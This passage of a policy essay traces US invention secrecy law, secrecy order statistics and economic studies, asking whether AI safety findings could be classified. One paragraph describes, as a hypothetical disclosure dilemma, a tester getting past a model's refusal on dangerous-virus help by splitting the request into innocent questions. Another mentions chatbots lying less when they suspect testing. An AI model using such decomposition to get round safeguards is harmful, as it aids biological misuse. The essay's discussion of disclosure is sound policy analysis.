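# Could governments classify AI safety findings? The record of secret inventions and what it suggests

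## How a government can make private research secret

Most official secrets begin inside a government, but governments also keep secret some research that private people did with their own money and without access to any official secret. The United States has had a law for this purpose since 1917, and its patent office still uses a descendant of that law to forbid some inventors to disclose their inventions. Other American rules cover nuclear physics, technical knowledge that crosses borders, and work under government contract. The people who wrote these laws and rules mostly had weapons, codes and reactors in mind. Whether the same powers could cover research on artificial intelligence (AI), including research on how AI systems fail, is a newer question. The century-old record of secret inventions is the main evidence of what would happen if they did.

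### The patent bargain

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited number of years. In exchange, the inventor has to describe the invention well enough for others in the field to reproduce it, and the patent office publishes the description. Both sides gain from this exchange, according to *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022), an economic study of wartime secrecy. The inventor gets a temporary monopoly, and with it a chance to earn back the cost of the research. Everyone else learns who owns what, can build on the idea while the patent lasts, and can make the invention freely once it runs out.

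The description in a patent application is also what a foreign military would most like to read. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), describes a copper-based paint that let American warships in the Second World War stay at sea for 18 months instead of docking about every six. The Navy's patent counsel told Congress in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to copy it in any reasonable time, but that a patent application for it "is a book which tells the complete story".

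While an invention is kept secret, the public gets no description of it and the inventor gets no patent. Judge Waterman, writing for a federal appeals court in *Halpern v. United States* (1958), observed that the inventor must wait until the need for secrecy ends and is meanwhile "unable to exploit the fruits of his labor". Some applicants lose much less than others. In December 1943 an official of the wartime petroleum agency pointed out that many firms were licensing inventions under secrecy and presumably collecting royalties on them. Patents then ran for seventeen years from the date of grant, so delaying the grant also delayed the end of the monopoly. A lone inventor with no government customer and no licensees gained little from the later expiry.

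### Five routes to secrecy

A **secrecy order** is an order from the patent office, made at another agency's request, that forbids disclosure of an invention described in a patent application and withholds the patent. The current provision, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, applies to inventions whether or not the government has a property interest in them. When the government has none, the order is called a John Doe order, after patent reviewers' slang for private inventors. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, such an order can cover an application that a private person or company produced without government support and entirely owns. The process starts with a patent application, so the office cannot impose an order on an inventor who never applies. Private inventors must therefore choose between publishing without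 patent protection and applying at the risk of an order.

**Classification** is the formal marking of information as secret under an executive order, which is a president's directive to government agencies. Current provisions of the Code of Federal Regulations implement President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which allows classification only of information that is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government. The FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*, a guide to the secrecy exemption in US freedom-of-information law, lists the other conditions: an authorised official must make the decision, the information must belong to a permitted category, and the official must judge that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. President Carter's earlier order, issued in 1978, was more explicit about private work. If the research drew on no classified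 information, officials could not classify it "until and unless the government acquires a proprietary interest". The same clause left secrecy orders on patents unaffected, so the patent office could still order an inventor to keep work secret when officials could not classify it.

US atomic energy law has a separate category for nuclear information, called **Restricted Data**. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what officials have since released. Because the definition depends only on subject matter, an idea belongs to the category from the moment someone has it, before any official has seen it. People therefore call such information **born secret**. It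 was unclear from the start how far the rule binds people with no tie to the government. In 1947 the Attorney General advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, that Congress seemed to have meant the law to cover all atomic development, "whether under government sponsorship or otherwise". He conceded that applying it to private work was "not lacking in difficulties" and that an amendment could settle the matter. The Commission passed his letter to Congress, which did not act on it.

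An **export control** is a licensing rule for sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or for sharing that knowledge with foreigners at home. Because foreigners can read journals, such a rule can also restrict publishing. An American planning paper of February 1941, preserved among the records of the military's patent advisory board, proposed extending export controls to plans, specifications and technical documents. It exempted material generally available to the public, since controlling that might look like "a form of indirect control of the press", and acknowledged that only complete censorship could come close to stopping the flow of technical information. By the 1970s the State Department's arms export rules covered cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations asked the department to rewrite the rules to meet constitutional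 objections.

The last route is **pressure through contracts, funding or informal requests**. A company that accepts a classified contract agrees to secrecy, and by 1950 procurement rules let the armed services forbid a contractor even to file a patent application on secret work. An agency that pays for research can attach conditions to the next grant. Officials can also simply ask, as the US Army did in August 1943, when it asked accredited reporters to leave radar out of their dispatches and radar manufacturers to keep it out of their advertisements. A more organised form is prepublication review, in which an author shows a manuscript to an agency that can ask for changes or delay. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, dealt with cryptographers this way in the 1970s. The House Committee on Government Operations summed up the agency's usual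 answer as "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why." An author could legally ignore that answer, but this was harder for someone who depended on federal grants or did not know which other rules might apply.

### From a wartime measure to a permanent law

Congress first authorised invention secrecy on 6 October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. The Commissioner of Patents could order an invention kept secret, and withhold the patent, if publication might harm public safety or defence, help the enemy or endanger the war effort. The power applied only in wartime, and no order could outlast the war.

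The law of 1 July 1940 removed both limits. France had just fallen and the United States was still neutral, so Congress dropped the requirement of a war and let the Commissioner withhold a patent for as long as he thought the national interest required. A year later it added criminal penalties and closed a gap in the original text by forbidding inventors to file abroad without a licence. In 1942 it extended the whole arrangement for the duration of the war. In October 1941 the Commissioner complained that the military reviewers were recommending too few secrecy orders, and said that an expert with the slightest doubt should recommend one. The patent office issued more than 11,000 orders during the war.

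The Commissioner met the defence agencies on 30 August 1945 and gave them 90 days to name the applications they wanted to hold back. A general order lifted most of the secrecy orders on 30 November, and 799 remained at the end of the year. The Secretary of Commerce had explained the haste in a September letter, which said that most of the inventions still under secrecy had commercial as well as military value. Such work is now called dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military or harmful applications.

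Gross shows that the power did not lapse in 1945. The country was still formally at war, so the 1940 law remained in force, and the number of secrecy orders soon began to rise again. Military officials worried about what would happen when the war formally ended. In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and three weeks later the military's patent board noted in a memorandum that a peacetime secrecy law had "Urgent" priority in the Defense Department's legislative programme. The next spring, the Navy's patent counsel warned Congress that a large body of classified material would become public as soon as the war legally ended.

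At the hearing on the bill in August 1951, no witness opposed it outright. A Defense Department patent adviser argued that the inventions for the next war are made during the peace before it. The spokesman for the patent lawyers' association accepted this, but called secrecy orders in peacetime "a drastic thing" and wanted every order to expire after a year unless officials reviewed it. A Navy witness objected that, with 3,000 orders in force, reviewers would have to re-examine about ten applications every working day. He said the Navy had already tried annual review and found it impossible with the staff it had. Representative Edwin Willis of Louisiana supported the bill but was uneasy about its breadth, because everyone associated secrecy with atomic weapons while the bill would also apply to paint.

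The U.S. Congress' *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* repealed the four earlier acts, brought every secrecy order still in force under the new law, and left atomic energy law unchanged. It kept the annual review of orders but suspended it during wars and national emergencies. When President Truman signed the bill on 1 February 1952, the emergency he had declared in December 1950 was still in effect. That emergency kept orders in force without review until March 1979, so the annual review did not operate for the law's first 27 years.

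The House Committee on Government Operations concluded in 1980 that Congress had never stated a rationale for invention secrecy in peacetime. That is slightly unfair to the lawmakers of 1951, whose report repeated the argument that peacetime research produces useful weapons. But the argument explains only why some peacetime inventions matter to the military. It doesn't help decide which of them are worth suppressing, or how much harm to the inventor and to everyone who might have built on the work is acceptable, and Willis's question about paint went unanswered.

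### Safety findings and capability findings

With AI, the same difficulty begins with deciding what kind of result a study has produced. A **safety finding** is a result about how an AI system can fail, deceive, be misused or be made safer. An example would be evidence that a chatbot lies less often when its instructions contain hints that someone is testing it. A **capability finding** is a result about what an AI system can do, how to make it more able, or what it has discovered. An example would be a training method that produces an equally good system with half the computing power.

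Some results can help both developers and attackers. Suppose a developer has trained a system to refuse requests for help making a dangerous virus, and an outside tester gets around the refusal by splitting the request into innocent-looking questions. The developer needs to know this to repair the safeguard. Other developers need it to check their own systems, and customers and lawmakers would want to know that the protection is weaker than they had thought. But the full write-up would also show people how to get the help the safeguard was meant to block, and reveal that the system can provide it. The tester could publish only how often the safeguard failed and leave out the questions. That version would be much less useful to an attacker, but other researchers could not repeat the test or learn from it how to build a better safeguard.

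Cryptographers have faced a version of this problem for decades, since a paper that shows how to break a cipher both warns the people who rely on it and helps anyone who wants to read their messages. The House Committee on Government Operations recorded the NSA's position that open research could lead foreign governments to adopt codes the agency could not break, and could also expose principles that protected American communications. By that reasoning, an agency can have grounds for suppressing work that makes systems more secure as well as work that makes them less secure. An official could therefore still try to keep a result secret even if it improved safety.

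### What different kinds of evidence can show

Statutes and court rulings establish what a government may do, but they are a poor guide to what it does, because agencies can use a broad power rarely or a narrow one often. Official counts show how many secrecy orders were issued and, where the government separates the figures, how many applied to private inventors, but not whether the suppressed inventions mattered to anyone.

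Economists have compared secret inventions with similar ones that stayed open to estimate the average effect of secrecy on firms and on later research. Gross argues that the Second World War suits this method unusually well because the secrecy programme was so large and ended so abruptly. Case histories can show how the effect came about, which an average leaves out. They trace who asked for secrecy, what the researcher did next and whether the secret held. But the best-known cases are often those in which someone fought back in public, and inventors who quietly complied have left far fewer records. The direct record for AI is short, and much of it dates from 2026.

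## What the Invention Secrecy Act orders and forbids

In February 2002 James Linick, a semi-retired engineer, applied for a US patent on a way to work out a munition's orientation in flight. Seven years earlier he had sold two patents on steerable munitions to Bofors, a Swedish arms company, for $2 million. The US Army had no interest in developing the new invention, as one of its patent lawyers later testified, but it recommended a secrecy order, which the patent office issued that August. The order was still in force almost ten years later, when Judge Wheeler (2012), in *Linick v. USA*, rejected Linick's claim for compensation. Linick's application went through most of the steps in the Invention Secrecy Act, which now makes up sections 181 to 188 of the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*.

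### From filing to order

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every application for sensitive material when it arrives. This includes provisional applications, the cheap placeholders that inventors file to secure an early date, according to the USPTO's *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing* (2023), a chapter of the manual for patent examiners. The House Committee on Government Operations reported in 1980 that screeners worked from lists of sensitive fields supplied by the defence agencies. The military's list was classified, so inventors could not check whether their subject was on it. In fiscal 1979 the office referred fewer than one application in twenty to the agencies.

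If the government has no property interest in the invention, the Commissioner of Patents must first judge that disclosure "might" be detrimental to national security, and then let the defence agencies inspect the application. One of those agencies must then conclude that disclosure "would" be detrimental. If the government does have a property interest, only the head of the interested agency has to make a judgment, and it is enough to think that disclosure "might" be detrimental. In both cases the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order once the agency has given that opinion.

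The law gives a private inventor a second opinion and a stricter test, but the stricter test may not add much in practice. Wheeler, ruling on a private inventor's claim, described the only requirement as a finding by the agency that disclosure "might harm national security". The House Committee on Government Operations thought even "would be detrimental" was too subjective, because nobody outside the agency could review the opinion and the Defense Department had delegated the power to form it to officials far down the ranks. The committee wrote that the patent office "waits table for invention secrecy". The office could try to talk an agency out of an order by showing that someone had already published the invention, but it could not refuse to issue it.

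The Act names the Defense Department and the old Atomic Energy Commission as defence agencies, and the President can designate others. President Eisenhower added the Justice Department in 1953, and President George W. Bush added the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. By 1980 the Justice Department had asked for only three orders, all on inventions from within the Federal Bureau of Investigation.

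What counts as a property interest is less clear. In 1951 a patent lawyer from the Atomic Energy Commission asked Congress whether a nonexclusive right under a contract would be enough. Congress promised an answer in the committee report on the bill, but the report did not settle the question, which was still open in 1980. This matters to university scientists because federal research grants commonly include clauses on patent rights. A scientist who thinks of an invention as private may find that the government needs to meet only the weaker test.

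### What the inventor may no longer do

A secrecy order applies to the invention, not just the application. Under the rules in the USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, the inventor may not reveal the invention, or any unpublished detail of it, to anyone who did not already know about it, including employees, unless the order permits it. If he has already told a US citizen in the United States, he must warn that person about the order and the penalties. If he has told a foreigner, he must not mention the order to that person, but must send their name and address to the patent office.

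A secrecy order also covers any other application that contains a significant part of the same material. In 2008 Linick split two more applications off from his first one, and the office issued secrecy orders on both within five months. Patent officials told Congress in 1980 that an order stays in effect until it lapses or the office rescinds it, even if the inventor abandons the application.

Losing the right to discuss an invention can hurt an inventor who needs a backer more than losing the patent. David Pelton Moore, an inventor and patent attorney, applied in 1955 for a patent on a rubber-based explosive that the United Mine Workers were considering financing. He told the House Committee on Government Operations that the secrecy order he received the next year "totally ended" the union's interest. The order lasted about a year, and he never learned which agency had asked for it. Until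 April 1980 the standard form did not name the agency, even though inventors had to persuade that agency and it owed any compensation.

The patent office continues to examine the application in private. Staff remove it from the office's computer files, print it on paper and give it to an examiner with a security clearance. If the invention qualifies for a patent, the office sends the inventor a notice of allowability, explaining that only the secrecy order prevents the patent from being granted. Linick received his in December 2007. According to the USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases*, if the examiner rejects the application, the inventor must file a complete appeal to keep it pending, but the appeal board will normally not hear the case until the order ends. An agency can also have an especially sensitive application sealed, so that not even cleared examiners see it. The Defense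 Department had two under seal in 1980.

The office issues three types of order, which differ in how much they let the inventor do.

| Type | When the office uses it | What the inventor may still do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Important technology with military or space uses | Use and share the information in ways that do not break export rules, and apply for patents in certain friendly countries |
| II | Classified or classifiable information, where the owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department | Disclose it under the ordinary rules for classified material |
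| III | Cases that fit neither of the other types, including classifiable information whose owner has no security agreement, and orders from agencies outside the Defense Department | Disclose it only with the Commissioner's written consent, though a permit attached to the order often relaxes this |

A defence contractor with a security agreement can therefore keep discussing a classified invention with cleared colleagues and customers. An independent inventor with the same idea would receive a Type III order and could not discuss it with anyone new without a permit. Most orders cover work that the government sponsored, and the Federation of American Scientists (2016) described those cases as "the government silencing itself".

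### Renewal, war and emergency

An order lasts one year. The agency can renew it for another year by notifying the patent office that it has decided the national interest still requires secrecy. The U.S. Code does not limit the number of renewals. The inventor receives notice of the renewal but no hearing.

War and national emergency suspend the yearly decision. An order in force or issued during a war lasts until a year after hostilities end. In a national emergency declared by the President, orders last until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman's emergency of 1950 therefore kept orders in force without review until Congress ended it in September 1978. The agencies then had six months to review their orders one by one, and they renewed about 3,300. One of these covered an application from 1933 that had been under an order since 1947. By 1980 the NSA was responsible for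 keeping it secret.

Presidents have kept at least one national emergency in force since November 1979, mostly to support economic sanctions, yet the patent office still treats secrecy orders as expiring after a year. The most likely explanation is that the National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires a President to specify the laws whose emergency powers he intends to use. To suspend the yearly review again, a President would probably have to name the Invention Secrecy Act.

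### How an order ends early

An inventor who wants an order lifted can approach the agency informally or petition the Commissioner. A petition arguing that secrecy is pointless because the information is already public has to identify the earlier publications and should include copies. The inventor can also offer to delete the sensitive part, as long as the rest still explains how to make the invention. For more limited relief, the inventor can petition for a permit to tell particular people or to apply for a patent abroad.

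The patent office forwards these petitions to the defence agency, which decides them, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice about the paperwork. The agency that wanted the secrecy therefore also decides whether to lift it. In the same notice, the office estimated that it would receive five petitions a year to rescind an order and 20 to modify one or permit disclosure.

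After a refusal, the inventor has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the patent office. Three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the order ended before the Secretary ruled. The House Committee on Government Operations objected to requiring inventors to petition before appealing, because Congress had removed a similar requirement from the bill in 1951. A patent official replied that the people who knew most about the subject could decide faster and more cheaply. That may be true, but the same people had already decided that the invention should be secret.

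The Commissioner cannot rescind an order until the agency says that disclosure would no longer do harm, and agencies can be slow to do this. In 1963 the office issued an order on radar-absorbing tiles that the Conductron Corporation made for the F-111 military aircraft. In 1970 Conductron told the Air Force that the material also had commercial uses, but that the company could not tell most engineers the tiles existed. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, partly because the rest of the field had advanced, but the secrecy order stayed in force until February 1975.

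### Filing abroad, and the penalties

An inventor cannot get around the Act by applying in another country first. Under the U.S. Code, anyone filing abroad for an invention made in the United States needs a licence from the Commissioner, unless six months have passed since the US filing and there is no secrecy order. This applies whatever the inventor's nationality. Someone who files abroad without a licence loses the right to a US patent, although the Commissioner can forgive a genuine mistake if the invention did not need secrecy.

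Most people who deal with this part of the patent office never see a secrecy order. Filing in the United States counts as a request for a licence to file abroad, and the office expects nearly 7,000 petitions a year from people who want a quick licence without having filed in the United States. The six-month rule puts some pressure on the agencies to act, because an inventor who has heard nothing six months after filing can file abroad. Linick's order came three days after the six months had ended.

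If an inventor breaks a secrecy order, the Commissioner can declare the invention abandoned from the moment of the violation. The inventor then loses the patent and every claim against the government based on the invention. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention without permission also faces a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both. This applies to colleagues and business partners as well as the inventor. Wilfully filing for a patent abroad without a licence carries the same penalty, even if the patent office never issued a secrecy order.

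### Why compensation is hard to get

The Act gives inventors a right to compensation for the damage that secrecy does to them, and for any use the government makes of the invention because they disclosed it. Inventors can claim compensation from the agency that asked for secrecy once the patent office finds that it would grant the patent if there were no order. If the two sides cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair. The inventor can sue for the rest, and the 75% cap does not limit the total they can recover.

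This has been less generous in practice than it looks. Linick waited nearly six years for the notice that let him claim, and the Army then took almost three more to give him a substantive answer. Inventors also have to prove that the order caused an actual loss, and Linick could not, because the companies he had approached before the order had shown little interest. The requirement keeps the government from paying for worthless ideas, but it is especially hard on an inventor who receives an order before approaching any buyers, because he needs evidence of demand for something he is not allowed to describe.

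Defense officials told the House Committee on Government Operations of 29 claims for compensation since 1945, about one for every thousand secrecy orders the military had requested. They had settled eight and denied ten, and most of the others were still pending or in court. The agencies maintained that an inventor lost nothing when an invention was useful only to the government and the government did not use it, because there was no other market. Two of the largest settlements went to International Telephone and Telegraph and to General Electric for radar inventions kept secret during the Second World War. Both settlements were largely for the government's use of the inventions, including infringement of the patents eventually issued, so they are weak evidence of what an inventor can recover for secrecy alone.

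### Britain, Germany and the NATO agreement

Section 22 of the UK Patents Act 1977 works in a similar way. The head of the British patent office can prohibit publication of an application if it contains a kind of information that the government has listed as possibly harmful to national security. A minister then decides whether publication would be harmful, and must reconsider within nine months of filing and at least once a year after that. Unlike the American Act, section 22 also covers information that could endanger public safety, even if it is unrelated to defence. British inventors have a weaker claim to compensation for the secrecy itself. If an inventor has suffered hardship, the minister may pay them with the Treasury's consent, but does not have to.

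Section 23 of the same Act restricts filing abroad. Since an amendment took effect in 2005, UK residents have needed permission only for applications that concern military technology or that might harm national security or public safety. Instead of seeking permission, they can file at home and wait six weeks before filing abroad. The American rule covers every invention made in the country, military or not.

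Germany has a stricter test for secrecy orders. Under section 50 of its Patent Act, the patent office can order secrecy only if the invention is a state secret as defined in the criminal code. This means that only a limited group of people have access to it and that it must be kept from foreign powers to avoid the danger of serious harm to the country's external security. The patent office decides this itself after hearing from the responsible ministry, and checks every year whether the reason still holds. It can also grant a patent on a secret invention and enter it in a special register, whereas an American inventor gets no patent until the order ends. Filing a state secret abroad without permission carries up to five years in prison, a heavier penalty than the American one.

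An inventor under a secrecy order could not safely seek a patent in an allied country without an agreement between the governments, because the patent office there might publish the application. NATO members signed an agreement to prevent this in Paris on 21 September 1960. It took effect the following January and now has more than two dozen parties. If one government keeps an invention secret for defence reasons but lets the inventor apply for a patent in another member country, the second government must keep the application secret too, and can lift the secrecy only when the first government asks. The second government can also require the inventor to give up any claim against it for losses caused by the secrecy, so an inventor allowed to file in several countries may not be able to claim compensation in each.

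The USPTO's list of countries where inventors under a Type I order can file does not match the membership of the NATO agreement. It includes Australia, Japan and South Korea, which have their own arrangements with the United States, but omits Poland, which joined the agreement in 1999. Inventors also cannot use the European Patent Office, which handles applications for many countries at once but has no such arrangement with the United States. They have to apply in each country separately, through the agency that requested the secrecy order.

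### Work that nobody tries to patent

The Act's main limit is that it applies only when someone files a patent application, so screeners don't review processes that companies keep as trade secrets or proofs that mathematicians publish. In 1978 the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but dropped the order within two months. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the agency's director later said that if Davida had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

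American patent law lets an inventor publish first and apply within the following year, although publication destroys the right to a patent in most other countries. By the time the screeners see such an application, an order would have little left to protect. An order also does not stop a second inventor who reaches the same idea independently, knows nothing of the order and does not apply for a patent. Under the Act, that person is free to publish an invention that the first inventor could go to prison for describing.

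## How many inventions are secret

At the end of September 2024 the US patent office had 6,471 secrecy orders in force, and had issued 356 in the previous twelve months. The office has released such figures for years, mostly in answer to freedom-of-information requests from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group in Washington. The number of secret inventions is somewhat lower than the number of orders, because one invention can lead to several applications, each with its own order, as Linick's did.

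### Orders in force since 1951

The table uses US government fiscal years, which end on 30 September. The rows for 2020 to 2024 come from FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of the patent office's numbers, and the rows for 2015 to 2019 come from an earlier edition.

| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Rescinded | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5,579 | 95 | 36 | 15 |
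| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 20 | 49 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2019 | 5,878 | 88 | 2 | 48 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 (unofficial) | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The 2025 row has weaker sources. The total and the number of John Doe orders come from *Your patent sucks*, a recorded talk by a patent attorney, Hansen (2026). The other two figures come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web page that has evidently been updated since its stated date. The numbers fit the official ones (6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543), so they probably originated with the patent office.

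The total has risen and fallen over the Act's history. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, it rose from 3,435 in the summer of 1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for the next twenty years. By 1980 it had fallen to about 3,500. FAS reported that it was back up to 5,909 in 1993, and *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2007* (Aftergood, 2007) reports that it had fallen to 4,942 by 2006. It has risen every year since, reaching 5,241 in 2011 and 5,445 in 2013, according to FAS. It passed the 1958 level in 2023.

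Private inventors received 270 of the 1,195 new orders issued from 2015 to 2024, or 23%. The office recorded 25 of these "John Doe" orders in 2023 and none in 2024, the year with by far the most new orders. The law review article *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) gives an average of 15 a year for 2020 to 2024, but no year was close to that average. It is hard to see why private inventors would produce 29 sensitive inventions one year and one the next. The office may have changed how it sorts applications, or recorded some orders late.

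Some John Doe orders are also milder than the term suggests. In 2020 the office issued 34 Type I orders, which let an inventor use and share the invention within export rules, and only 11 orders of all other types. So at least ten of that year's 21 John Doe orders must have been Type I.

### New orders as a share of applications

Very few applicants receive an order. The director of the patent office told Congress that it had received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2% more than the year before (Squires 2026). The 102 new orders that year amount to about one for every 4,700 applications, and the 18 John Doe orders to about one for every 26,000. The overall share was higher in 2024, at about one in 1,300, and higher still in 1979, when the office issued 243 orders on 107,409 applications, or one in 440.

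The patent examiners' union gave a lower figure in October 2025, when it challenged an order by President Trump that took away examiners' bargaining rights on national security grounds. The union wanted to show that secrecy work is a minor part of the office's business. Its court motion put the number at about 50 of the 600,000 applications that arrive each year, or one in 12,000, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*.

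The 600,000 probably includes requests to continue examining older applications, which Squires left out of his count of new filings. The union's figure of 50 is harder to explain, because only 2020, with 45 new orders, comes close to it in the table, and the average from 2015 to 2024 was about 120. The union may have used an old number, but it more likely meant orders resulting from the office's own screening, since its motion was about the screeners' workload. That would leave out applications that agencies and contractors had already marked as classified when they filed. In 1979 such applications accounted for 200 of the 243 orders, and the remaining 43 are close to the union's figure. Either way, the union was counting new orders in a year, so its figure doesn't conflict with the thousands still in force from earlier years.

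### How long an order lasts

Neither the patent office nor FAS gives the ages of the orders in force, but we can use the table to estimate how long orders last. From 2015 to 2024 the office rescinded 244 orders, while the number in force at the start of each year averaged about 5,800. An order therefore had roughly a 0.4% chance of ending in a given year. If that rate stayed constant and applied equally to every order, half of today's orders would still be in force after about 165 years.

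That is not a forecast, because annual rescissions ranged from none in 2021 to 77 in 2018, and an agency could release hundreds of orders at once. But the rate isn't needed to show that most of the orders are old. Even if all 1,195 orders issued from 2015 to 2024 were still in force at the end of that period, the other 5,276, over four-fifths of the total, must have been more than ten years old.

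Rescissions were more common in the past. *Congratulations, your genius patent is now a military secret*, a 2016 Bloomberg article reprinted in the Indiana Lawyer, dated the decline to the years after 2001. The office rescinded 47 orders in 2008 (Aftergood, *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2008*, 2008) and 45 in 2009 (FAS, 2009), but has averaged 24 a year since 2015. Owners rarely petition for release, and an agency that owns an invention has little reason to petition against a secrecy order it requested.

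The review that followed the end of Truman's emergency had a much larger effect. The agencies renewed about 3,300 orders. If the total beforehand was still within its usual range of 4,100 to 5,100, they let at least 800 lapse in six months, over three times as many as the office rescinded from 2015 to 2024. Part of the difference must be due to outdated orders that had piled up during the emergency, and fewer should remain now that review is yearly. Still, the agencies renewed all of the nearly 6,000 orders they had to reconsider in 2021, and it is hard to believe that a careful review would have found every one still necessary.

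### What the secret inventions are about

The best public clue to the inventions' subject matter is which agency asked for each order. From 2015 to 2024, the Navy sponsored 582 of the 1,195 new orders and the Air Force 321, together three-quarters of the total. The Army sponsored 136 and the Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear weapons, 34. The NSA sponsored only nine. Another 40 were for inventions of foreign origin.

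The jump in 2024 came from several military offices. The Navy went from 55 new orders to 168, the Air Force from 43 to 113, and the Defense Technology Security Administration, a Pentagon office that deals with export controls, from 2 to 46. The figures include no John Doe orders, so most likely the military changed what it chose to protect in its own and its contractors' work, or cleared a backlog that year. FAS published the figures without an explanation.

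Many of these inventions are not secret in the ordinary sense. Of the 1,195 orders, 546 (46%) were Type I. Another 232 were Type II, which covers classified material, and 49 of those involved foreign security agreements. The Defense Department also requested 375 Type III orders, the strictest kind, equal to 31% of the total.

The oldest orders date from the early 1940s. The Indiana Lawyer cites Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, who believes they almost certainly concern nuclear technology. This fits a case from the House Committee on Government Operations, in which an application filed in 1940 had been under an order since 1942 and the Department of Energy was the order's sponsor by 1980. The Indiana Lawyer also names cryptography and communications for guiding weapons as fields where orders are common.

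Inventions released from secrecy could reveal more, but few of them are published as patents. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists six patents granted on formerly secret applications in 2014 and three in 2015, when the office rescinded 36 orders. When FAS asked about the 77 orders rescinded in 2018, the office had no record of any resulting patent. The inventions may still have qualified for patents. In September 1977, the office had 2,802 secret applications that it would have granted if not for the secrecy orders, more than half of all applications under secrecy. But after decades of secrecy, a patent may no longer be worth the cost of finishing the application.

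### The screening lists

According to IPWatchdog, the examiners' union said that 25 examiners screen applications alongside their other work and spend little more than two minutes on each. At 600,000 applications a year, that comes to about 800 hours of screening per examiner.

Outsiders have been able to read only one of the screeners' lists in full, the Patent Security Category Review List of January 1971, which was still in use twenty years later. *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991) describes it as 24 pages covering 21 groups of technology, with only five pages of revisions since. Screeners in 1991 also had a secret list of about 500 pages, the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which covered technologies that the Defense Department considered crucial to the military capabilities of potential adversaries. A public version was about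 100 pages long.

Much of the 1971 list is predictable, such as chemical warfare agents. But FAS (2010) pointed out that it also included solar cells more than 20% efficient, as ordinary rooftop panels now are, and energy conversion systems more than 70 to 80% efficient. Nestor adds noise devices for psychological warfare, any weapons system whose components "would bring about a unique result", and inflatable boats, whose inventors would have had little reason to expect a military review.

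FAS asked whether publishing efficient solar technology could really have harmed national security, or whether suppressing it would have done more harm. The question is fair, but an entry on the list led only to a review. In 1979 the office referred 4,829 applications to the defence agencies and issued 43 orders on applications that had arrived without classification markings, so reviewers let through about 99% of the unmarked applications they saw. The list is evidence that officials considered efficient solar cells worth checking, but not that they ever suppressed one.

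The government blacked out almost all of a later list, from May 2009, before releasing it, so outsiders can't tell whether the screeners were looking for AI methods. Secrecy could also extend beyond military technology. In April 2012 the patent office asked for public comments on whether the government should withhold patents whose publication would harm the country's economic security. Congress has not added such a test to the Act, which still refers only to national security.

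### What the counts leave out

The official figures count every secrecy order equally, whether it covers a useless invention or a major advance in radar. They don't include descriptions of the inventions or the reasons for keeping them secret. FAS complained in 2011 that they also lack any "figure of merit" for judging whether an order was valid. In 2013 it added that nobody could tell from the figures whether an inventor had challenged an order or what damage the order had done.

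The figures also leave out people who avoid the patent office, or drop a line of work, because they fear an order. A low number of John Doe orders could therefore mean that the government seldom interferes with private research or that private researchers have learned to stay away. The first explanation is more plausible for inventors as a whole, because most know little about secrecy orders. Hansen had practised patent law for more than 25 years without a client receiving one. The second explanation may matter more in a few fields close to weapons or codes, where people know the risk.

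The hardest thing to learn is whether an order prevented any harm. That would require knowing whether a foreign military lacked the idea, would have found it in the patent, and could have used it before inventing it independently. The agencies may have evidence of this in particular cases, but they have not published it. Researchers can study only the inventions that agencies have released, which are the ones officials had decided were no longer dangerous.

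## What statistical studies of secret patents found

Economists have studied two groups of secret inventions that agencies eventually released. The larger group dates from the Second World War, and the other consists of patents that inventors applied for between 1982 and 2000. Both studies estimate how much secrecy reduced **follow-on invention**, meaning later work that builds on an earlier invention. Economists can't observe this directly, so they count citations. A patent cites the earlier patents closest to it, and an invention that many later patents cite has probably led to a lot of further work. In the 1940s, patent examiners rather than inventors chose nearly all citations, so a citation from that period shows that two inventions were closely related, but not that the second inventor had read about the first.

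### Why a simple comparison misleads

Gross found that patents with wartime secrecy orders later received more than 1.5 times as many citations as the typical patent from the same year and technical class. Officials tended to choose important inventions for secrecy, and these would have attracted many citations anyway, so the difference doesn't show that secrecy helped them. Economists call this problem selection. One wartime reviewer wrote that he asked whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war effort and whether the enemy could use the information.

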